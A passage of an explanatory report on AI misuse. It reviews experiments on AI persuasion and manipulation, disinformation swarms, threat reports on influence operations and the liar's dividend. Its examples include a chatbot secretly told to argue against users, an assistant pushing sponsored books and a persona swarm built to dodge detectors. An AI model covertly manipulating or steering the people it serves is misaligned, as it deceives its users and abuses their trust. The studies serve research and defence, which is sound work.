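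Random assignment makes this design a good way to compare persuaders, but the measure doesn't capture whether the new opinion lasts, whether anyone acts on it, or what happens when an opponent replies. Researchers also pay people to have these conversations, whereas a campaign would have to find people who want to have them.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

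They then compared the things that might make a model more persuasive:

- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
- **Later training.** Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of equal size, released months apart, differed by 3.5 points.
- **Instructions.** Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive.
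- **Personal data.** Giving the model information about the listener added 0.4 points on average, and never more than one.

People without a large laboratory can also use later training to make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would persuade a listener most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote a dozen or more possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

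The weak result for personal data surprised many people, because tailored messages had been a leading worry. An earlier study by Salvi and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, had suggested that personal data makes AI more persuasive. In that study, 900 people held short online debates with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates that weren't ties. Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample and tried several ways of using personal data, so their estimate deserves more weight, at least for political opinions.

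The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Fact-checking rated 81% of claims as accurate across all models, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% under instructions to rely on information. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

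The evidence is against the idea that the models persuade by lying. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of packing in so many claims. This is mildly good news, since a rule requiring persuasive AI to be accurate would hardly burden honest users, but such a rule would also leave most of the persuasive power in place.

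Elections are a harder test, because people hold firmer opinions about candidates than about minor policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that backed one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The conversations had only three to five exchanges, but they shifted preferences more than traditional video adverts usually do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

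Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. Nature Asia (2025) reported that in all three countries, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might have put them on guard, but the models still succeeded. However, a voter at home could close the chat window.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

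A party or an intelligence service would hire people who are more persuasive than random members of the public, so the labour premise depends on how AI compares with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited several groups of persuaders and gave the skilled ones strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000.

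One group came from a tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed over four rounds. Another consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The third group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The people they talked to weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

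| Human persuaders | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate analysis of that later experiment. No individual persuader reliably did better than the AI.

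When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits cut the number of claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Per sentence, AI seems to be about as good as a top debater, but it is more persuasive overall because it gets through far more material in the same time.

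This result may not carry over to speech, where people can't take in 300 words at a glance. It also concerns strangers, and a friend, a doctor or a trusted local politician has advantages that a debating champion lacks.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, about ten months after the conversation for most of them. Among those who answered, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. An election campaign would therefore do best to talk to people shortly before they vote, when its rivals are also trying to reach them.

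### Acting against one's own interest

These results concern opinions given in surveys, which people can change without risking anything. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that machines far surpass people only where a human limitation, usually speed, decides the outcome, as in chess. They think that much of the outcome of persuasion is unpredictable and that skilled people are already close to the best anyone can do.

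They also criticize the usual tests because subjects risk little. In one evaluation they discuss, some subjects only reported whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so such results are weak evidence about whether AI could talk someone into something dangerous.

Critics reply that later results have already refuted the prediction. Whether they have depends on what the participants stood to lose.

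| Study | What participants did | What it cost them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Rated political statements | Nothing | Average effect of 9.4 points |
| Lin and colleagues | Stated a preferred candidate | Nothing | Larger effect than video adverts |
| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026 | Signed real petitions | A few minutes and some emails | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signatures |
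| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026 | Gave to charity | Up to £1 | AI raised gifts by 21p, canvassers by 7p |
| Liu and colleagues | Answered a quiz for a reward | Part of the reward | Accuracy fell from 70% to 55% with AI |

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about petitions for causes such as nuclear disarmament. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Supplying information was the most effective method for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. The models mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while most of the signatures they gained came from people who already did. These results make it hard to infer behaviour from the large body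 of research on attitudes.

The donation test compared AI with professional canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. Participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity, and AI raised three times as much as the canvassers did. This is an impressive result against trained people, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies, since giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's interest.

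In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct quiz answers while a partner tried to steer them towards either the right answer or the wrong one. The partner was either a person, who earned money for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, participants followed Claude 46% of the time and the human persuaders 35% of the time. Those who followed the bad advice lost money, but they did not knowingly act against their interest, since they thought the answer was right. The comparison is also limited because the human persuaders were ordinary online workers.

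The prediction still stands as worded, because no experiment has compared AI with trained persuaders at getting people to do something that seriously harms them. Ethics committees will probably never allow one. The evidence does weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that speed was irrelevant to most tasks outside games and a few technical jobs, but the test with the slowed-down AI suggests that speed determines who wins in written persuasion. They did allow for teams of people with simple automated tools, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues barred their debaters from pasting in prepared text. A team with a good stock of ready answers might therefore close the gap, although its members would still need to be paid and could still refuse to do the work.

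### Does deliberate manipulation work better?

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, and others with a model that had the same goal but no such instructions. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

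The instructions made the model more manipulative. With them, 30% of its replies in the policy conversations contained at least one manipulative technique, such as an appeal to guilt or a false promise, compared with 9% without them. But the more manipulative model was often no better at changing people's minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while vilifying an outside group and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and a model may well resort to guilt when it is already failing to persuade someone.

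Results also varied with the subject. Compared with the cards, AI did best in finance and worst in health. In finance, it also led more people to stake part of a small bonus on their chosen investments. One possible reason for the health result is that Gemini's safety training made it stiff and repetitive on medical topics. Because a model's persuasiveness may vary this much between subjects, a single score for "manipulation" would be misleading.

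### Eight weeks with an assistant that argues

The biggest gap in this research is between the effect of a conversation and how often one starts. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue with some users about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, by taking the side each user opposed, but only when the subject came up naturally. For comparison, another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

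The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight-week stealth campaign moved it by 0.034. In a ballot on a $1,500 monthly payment, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 points and the stealth campaign by about one, too little to distinguish from zero.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks it had come up for only a third of users in the stealth group, and Velez and colleagues had to add economic news and suggested topics to raise that to 60%. But that can't be the whole explanation. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved by 0.36, as people did on average in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 (0.36 × 0.51). The actual effect was less than a fifth of that.

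The chatbot's argument was shorter, with a median of 54 words mentioning basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Its effect may also have faded before the final survey, since it was larger among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening for the topic in the previous day. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard over twice as many persuasive arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more convinced.

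Users were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but then more people would notice the bias, as they did in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot and changed only its instructions, so a model trained to persuade might be more effective. Their study is still the best available evidence on ordinary use, and it should lower most people's estimate of how much a secretly partisan assistant could shift public opinion.

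### Would personal assistants filter out the attacks?

In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction, LeCun's spam-filter argument assumes that each person's assistant will be at least as smart as the AI trying to persuade that person.

The assumption about intelligence seems fairly safe for people with a good assistant. Persuasion doesn't require the best model, as the small open-weight one showed, so an attacker's advantage in intelligence would matter little. Recognising an attack is harder. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find the techniques on their list, so a filter could catch them too, but removing guilt and fear would remove some of the least effective ones. The filter could also remove false claims, but in the contests with debaters, accurate claims persuaded about as well as inaccurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

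A long series of true but one-sided claims would remain, and a spam filter can't counter those. The assistant would have to supply the other side of the case, as an adviser would, and the user would have to want that advice. Some users may not, because although few people want spam, many want to keep talking to a charming stranger.

LeCun also assumes that the assistant is loyal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose one of five books, and some people chose with an AI that had a sponsored book to promote. By chance, 20% would have picked a sponsored book, but between 22% and 61% did, depending on the experimental condition. An assistant promoting a product can evidently steer a shopper with no firm preference much further than Velez and colleagues' chatbot could steer a voter.

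Filtering should therefore help most against unsolicited messages, where the comparison with spam is sound. It offers least protection when the persuader is the assistant itself or someone the user has chosen to trust. Outsiders can check an assistant for disloyalty, because covert persuasion has to appear in what it writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for answers that have become more political.

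### Skill, patience and numbers

The first test for a change of nature is whether a limiting input has disappeared. AI's persuasive skill doesn't yet pass that test for mass political opinion, because attention is still scarce. Suppose one voter in a hundred had a conversation with an AI just before an election that moved them by 12.9 points. Average opinion across the electorate would shift by about 0.13 points, and less if the other side did the same. A shift that small could decide a very close vote, but a good advert could also do that. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Velez and colleagues.

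Persuasion works differently when the persuader needs only a few people and can get them talking. A fraudster, an extremist recruiter or a spy cultivating a source may have to spend weeks on one target, and most of these attempts fail. As with spear phishing, the supply of skilled labour limited these operations. Average effects are also a poor guide to this kind of harm. If an operator contacts 10,000 employees in the hope that one will hand over a password, the operation can succeed even if the average effect is almost zero.

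In such cases, reaching many people probably matters more than persisting with each one. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in getting people to follow its suggestions, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each further question, mostly because people learned to resist its wrong answers. Once they had confidently rejected one, they followed its later suggestions 60% of the time rather than 73%. The human persuaders saw no such drop. However, these were brief exchanges about trivia, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on a trusted companion over several months, where persistence might well be effective.

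AI can let new actors take part in manipulation. One person with a modest computer and the right training data could give a small model persuasive ability that used to require a skilled staff, but would still need to find people willing to listen. For targeted manipulation, this meets the test for a change in the nature of misuse.

The checks have held up better, since listeners still grow suspicious, users still leave, and auditors can read what a chatbot writes. But a human canvasser who learns that their charity is a fraud can quit and tell a reporter, whereas a model without effective safeguards will go on to the next conversation.

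## Disinformation: does cheap production change what people see and believe?

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. It often reaches the public through an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to shift opinion or behaviour. These operations may also spread true stories under false names. Researchers supplied the audience in the persuasion experiments, but a real operation has to find its own, which takes more than producing text at low cost.

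### Where an influence operation needs labour

An influence operation has five steps, and a shortage of workers held some of them back much more than others.

| Step | What it takes | Was labour the limiting input before AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Producing content | Writers, translators, video makers | Often, especially for fluent work in a foreign language |
| Running accounts | People to invent personas, post and reply | Yes |
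| Gaining distribution | Followers, advertising money, a platform's recommendations or a willing editor | Partly |
| Holding attention | Time the audience could spend on something else | No |
| Changing belief or behaviour | Trust, good arguments, sometimes a long conversation | Yes for conversations, rarely for broadcasts |

The first two steps can still involve many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against critics of the government that used at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. AI could do much of this work.

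People disagree mainly about the later steps, and simple arithmetic shows why:

total views = number of posts × average views per post

Suppose an operation publishes 1,000 posts and 50 people see each one, for 50,000 views. With AI it can publish 100,000 posts. If the average stays at 50 views per post, the total rises to 5 million. But if the audience has no attention to spare, the average falls to half a view per post and the total is still 50,000. Sceptics expect something close to the second result. People who worry about AI personas expect AI to raise the average as well as the number of posts.

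### Why more falsehoods may not find more readers

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that demand limits the consumption of misinformation much more than supply does. They were responding to the many commentators who predicted, soon after ChatGPT appeared, that AI would swamp the public with falsehoods. Extra supply, they argued, matters only if people want misinformation they can't find, but misinformation is already free and plentiful, and most of it goes unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little of it, while a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions seek it out. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand explains the difference.

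Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubt that better fakes would matter much. Photoshop has let people make convincing false pictures for decades, and real pictures taken out of context give fact-checkers more trouble than elaborate fakes do. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they wouldn't see the improved fakes. AI can also help honest journalists. Because people consume far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. AI does lower the cost of writing tailored messages, but not the cost of delivering them.

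This is a good argument about the average news reader in a rich democracy, but Simon, Altay and Mercier say they have much less evidence about other countries. The argument is also weaker for small groups. If a few thousand people already consume most of the falsehoods about a minority, better material might push some of them towards violence without affecting the average reader.

Two of the three, Simon and Altay, returned to the subject after the 2024 elections. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) argues that attention is the main bottleneck and adds evidence that even people who see political messages seldom change their minds. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta adverts during the 2024 American presidential election. Yet a review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections.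 In another experiment, 1.7 million voters each saw an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect.

Those experiments tested conventional campaigning, and a conversation with AI can change opinions more. Simon and Altay accept this, but point out that getting people into such a conversation costs more than showing them an advert. They also accept that AI content could have a stronger effect on subjects where little other information is available. Their view of AI companions has shifted a little. In 2023, they mentioned only in a footnote that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, and called the idea entirely speculative. By 2025, one of the six main arguments they set out to answer was about relationships with AI.

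### Personas that imitate a crowd

The case for a change in kind depends on AI improving distribution. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a rigid schedule.

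A swarm of AI agents could map who talks to whom on a platform and what each community believes. It could then place personas in the communities that matter most, giving them suitable slang and irregular posting times so that they aren't similar enough for older detectors to notice. The agents could test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work. They could also stay for years and become familiar members of a group.

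The aim would be to make an opinion look more common than it is. Suppose ten members of a town's online group complain that the mayor's office ignores their letters. Their agreement is fairly good evidence if they are ten separate people, but it counts as only one person's claim if one operator runs all ten accounts. The other members can't tell the difference, and they joined to hear from their neighbours, not to find misinformation. The argument from demand doesn't cover this case well, because the complaints may be true even though the number of people making them is faked.

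The best-studied influence operation from before generative AI is a large Twitter campaign run in 2016 by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A sceptic would take this as proof that mass persuasion is hard. Schroeder and colleagues think the cause was the cost and slowness of human staff, which AI could overcome. The data fit both explanations. An operation with AI personas that reached many ordinary users would support the second, but so far no one has documented one on that scale.

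Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money. They also discuss trends that could limit the harms, such as growing scepticism about unverified content. Harmless swarms used as a countermeasure would be at a disadvantage, since outrage spreads well online and honest campaigners can't impersonate people. Schroeder and colleagues instead propose that platforms look for accounts that act together more often than chance would explain. Platforms could do this without deciding what is true, though attackers could train their agents to imitate a real grassroots movement. Platforms may also be reluctant to find fake accounts that inflate their audience figures.

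*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, finds that components of autonomous swarms, including memory, planning and consistent personas, are already emerging, but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed. It distinguishes swarms from ordinary botnets, from sets of AI personas that people still direct, and from human-led campaigns that use AI for some of the work. The distinction matters for the labour premise because only a swarm would replace most of the staff.

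One existing tactic doesn't need human readers at first. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit and that are unpleasant to use. Schroeder and colleagues infer from the sites' design that their main audience is the software that collects text for training language models. The operators apparently hope that chatbots will later repeat the claims. Volume could help here in a way that it doesn't on social media, because software isn't limited by attention as people are. However, the tactic works only if people ask chatbots about politics. In a 2024 survey cited by Simon and Altay, only 7% used generative AI for political news, though that share has probably grown since.

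### What developers have caught

AI companies can see how people use their models, so their threat reports give an unusually close view of influence operations. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including some involved in scams and hacking. OpenAI rates influence operations on a six-level "Breakout Scale". At the first level, an operation stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its original audience. Operations rate higher if news outlets or public figures take up their material. According to The Decoder, none of the operations in OpenAI's first influence-operation report rated above the second level.

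Many later operations also reached few people. "Stop News" published videos with an AI newsreader. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and OpenAI calculated that its YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, with no sign that anyone reshared them. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably run from China, that blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI put that campaign at the first level. A Russian campaign centred on a fake Israeli think tank was far more elaborate, with a website full of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Even so, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concluded that the campaign's audiences were relatively small.

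The most useful observation about distribution comes from OpenAI's February 2026 report, and it fits the sceptics' claim well. A content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar used ChatGPT to write social media comments in batches, which various accounts then posted. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting accounts was probably the main reason. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but ChatGPT wrote the successful and unsuccessful posts at the same time, so differences in writing quality are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

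Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

"Dark Clark" was a Russian effort to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. At least one such event took place. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Polish news story about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI put the operation at the fifth level, and it was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian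 and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

AI contributed little to this operation. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and less often to make fakes. Tricking the schools took a plausible email, which a person could easily have written. The operation also ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know they worked for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was the employees' own honest research. The operators thus used deception to get help from people who might have refused it, as spies did long before AI.

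"Bogus Bylines" is better evidence that AI can help with distribution. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published almost 100 of the articles. The operators' social media comments, by contrast, attracted few views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write English good enough for legitimate outlets. Skilled writers were a limiting input here, because good writing helps an article get past an editor and reach an established readership. But some of the outlets had few requirements for their authors. One fake journalist posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that is open to anyone and where staff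 don't review posts before publication.

### What the caught operations can show

Known operations may be the clumsy ones. Linvill thinks using ChatGPT for office work helped get the Russians caught. A more careful group could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no AI company would see its requests. The Chinese staff OpenAI described already used locally run models. OpenAI also has an interest in appearing vigilant and unlikely to cause much harm. The threat reports therefore show that many operations that use AI fail to find an audience, but they can't establish how well the best ones do.

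The rise from level two to level five also doesn't prove that AI is making operations more effective. The highest rating depended on one forged identity and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. OpenAI had also obtained the operators' internal reports, which let it trace effects it might otherwise have missed. Those reports are biased too, because the Russians took credit for some events they hadn't caused.

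Refusals by one company's model don't necessarily stop an operation. According to OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, ChatGPT refused to help a Chinese user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The user later asked ChatGPT to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Rare hashtags from the report appeared on several platforms, though few people engaged with the posts.

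Audience size is a poor measure of intimidation. In the Chinese campaign against critics, staff forged documents, impersonated American officials and filed abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts. Schroeder and colleagues fear that swarms could send a journalist or politician personal abuse from thousands of seemingly unrelated accounts until the target withdraws from public life. Such an operation doesn't have to compete for attention, because people tend to notice messages about themselves. It mainly needs labour to write and adapt the abuse, which AI can supply. One person with a grudge could then do what used to require an organisation, so harassment meets the test of new actors much more easily than mass propaganda does.

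### Evidence from elections

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024. Simon and Altay conclude that AI mattered much less in those elections than familiar influences, including politicians' willingness to lie. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, agree that synthetic content has so far been more or less irrelevant to the decline of democracy, because democratic institutions face so many other threats. Their agreement carries some weight because they are not dismissive of AI in general, and expect AI agents to bring both serious dangers and real benefits for democracies.

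Schroeder and colleagues are more worried by the same elections. They cite the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States as evidence that AI-supported interference has already happened. The sceptics' conclusion can still hold, since interference can occur without changing a result.

Small effects on a large election would be very hard to detect because many things influence the result and researchers can't randomly assign voters to a foreign government's secret campaign. Even the eight-month advertising experiment needed nearly 2 million people to detect slight differences in turnout. The evidence from 2024 is good enough to rule out the predicted catastrophe, but a shift of a few thousand votes in a close contest could easily have gone undetected. That evidence is also too old to show how AI affected the American midterms of November 2026, when campaigns and foreign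 governments had much more capable models.

Lazar and Cuéllar add that any advantage is likely to be temporary, because a tool that helps one side in one election will help the other side in the next. This is reassuring about ordinary competition between parties, but less so if the winner uses the years between elections to weaken the courts or rewrite election law.

### Music streaming as a parallel

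Social media companies rarely publish how much of their content is AI-generated and how many people see it, but the music service Deezer publishes comparable figures. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from nearly 30,000 in August 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). On peak days they make up more than half of all new music, but they account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, with no real listener. If the same fraud rate still applied, real listening to these tracks could be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

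Poor quality doesn't seem to be the reason. In a blind test for Deezer, people heard two AI songs and one human one, and 97% couldn't tell which was which. The figures therefore support the claim that supply alone doesn't create an audience, even when the material sounds real.

But Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. The figures reflect these restrictions, and a service without them might see a much larger share. Deezer may also miss some tracks. Michigan Public reported that the company's detector could recognise only songs made with certain tools, though Deezer says it has since become better at spotting others.

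The comparison is also between one day's uploads and listening across the whole catalogue, which includes decades of popular songs. Most new human music probably gets few streams too. Many of the uploaders use fake streams to collect royalties, so they aren't looking for listeners. A propagandist can use fake likes to make a post look popular, but still has to reach real people.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other streaming services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Earlier in the year the figure was 43%, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*. In a separate survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a large collection is not much, and people who switch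 to Deezer may not be typical of other services' users. Still, AI content can evidently reach most of an audience without their noticing, even if it takes up very little of their time. If disinformation spread the same way, many people would each see a little of it, which would probably do little to change votes but might well affect how far people trust what they see.

### Doubt about genuine evidence

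A politician who appears in a damaging recording can call it a fake. The more people know about AI, the more plausible the excuse becomes, even if no one has made a fake of that politician. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". It requires almost no labour and doesn't depend on a fake fooling anyone, so the sceptics' points about distribution don't apply to it.

Schroeder and colleagues describe a wider effect, in which people stop trusting platforms and one another because they know that machines may have written much of what they read. They may accuse real users of being bots. Some campaign operators might welcome exposure, because news of a secret campaign can spread as much confusion as the campaign itself.

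General suspicion is harmful because most news is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone reads 1,000 news items, of which 950 are true and 50 are false. She believes 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. If a scare about AI makes her more suspicious of everything and both rates fall by ten percentage points, she will believe 5 fewer false items and 95 fewer true ones. Doubting everything equally therefore does more harm than good unless false items are at least about as common as true ones.

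There is some evidence that people are already too sceptical of true news, although they are good at recognising false news. It comes from a meta-analysis, cited by Simon and Altay, of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. The meta-analysis doesn't show that AI caused this scepticism, and trust in many institutions was declining before generative AI existed. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* reports interviews with 45 news users in Mexico, the United States and Britain, who saw AI as partly a continuation of older problems and partly a break with the past because of its lifelike sound and video. Interviews like these can show what people worry about, but not whether they now reject genuine evidence more often.

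Simon, Altay and Mercier found limited evidence that claiming that real evidence is fake can help a politician, but they doubt that AI makes much difference. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before anyone could produce a convincing AI copy of his voice. They argue that the success of such denials depends more on partisanship and on how much people already trust the speaker than on AI. They also warn that excessive alarm about AI can reduce trust in accurate news.

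Their argument is sound for a famous politician whose supporters have already made up their minds. It is less convincing for a recording of an unknown police officer or a local official, whom most people have no opinion about. Such recordings have been a check on abuse because they were hard to fake, which they no longer are. People can still rely on the reputation of whoever publishes a recording, on other witnesses and on journalists who trace where it came from. These safeguards should protect countries with several trusted news organisations fairly well. Where the government controls the press, a video from a bystander's phone may be the only evidence, and officials can now dismiss it more easily.

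## Attacks by individuals and small groups

Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers doesn't need anyone's attention or agreement, so the scarcity of attention, which is sceptics' main reason for calm about disinformation, doesn't protect against such attacks. People who fear these attacks think the world has been fairly safe so far because very few people have both the skill and the wish to cause mass harm.

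### Ability and motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that large-scale destruction takes both ability and motive, and he suspects that the two seldom go together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill as many people as possible, but lacks the skill and discipline for anything worse than a shooting. If AI could guide the loner through every step and help when something went wrong, the loner would have the expert's ability without the expert's reasons for restraint.

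The pattern has exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. Amodei points out that none of these attackers used a contagious agent, which he thinks was beyond even their abilities. Aum's attack also gives sceptics some support, since an organisation with skilled members killed fewer people than some lone gunmen have.

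Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 100 million adults. Of these, 100 want to kill as many people as possible, and 10,000 have the skill to do it with a biological weapon. If the wish and the skill were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be:

100 × (10,000 ÷ 100,000,000) = 0.01

If skilled people are only a tenth as likely as everyone else to have the wish, the expected number of people with both the wish and the skill falls to 0.001. If AI then gives the skill to half of the 100 people who have the wish, the number rises to 50. Impatience, the AI's safeguards and the difficulty of getting materials might each stop nine in ten of those remaining, which would leave 0.05, still fifty times the original figure. But if AI triples everyone's chance of having the skill, the number rises only from 0.001 to 0.003. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much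 AI helps people who start with almost no skill.

Besides a capable model, the argument requires four conditions: a lack of skill must be what stops would-be attackers, AI must help them more than the tools they already have, its safeguards must fail, and people who want to attack must actually use it. The last condition is easy to meet for hackers and fraudsters, who usually want money or secrets, because these motives are much more common than a desire for mass murder. Cybersecurity also has by far the best evidence on the other three conditions.

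### Breaking into a hardened network

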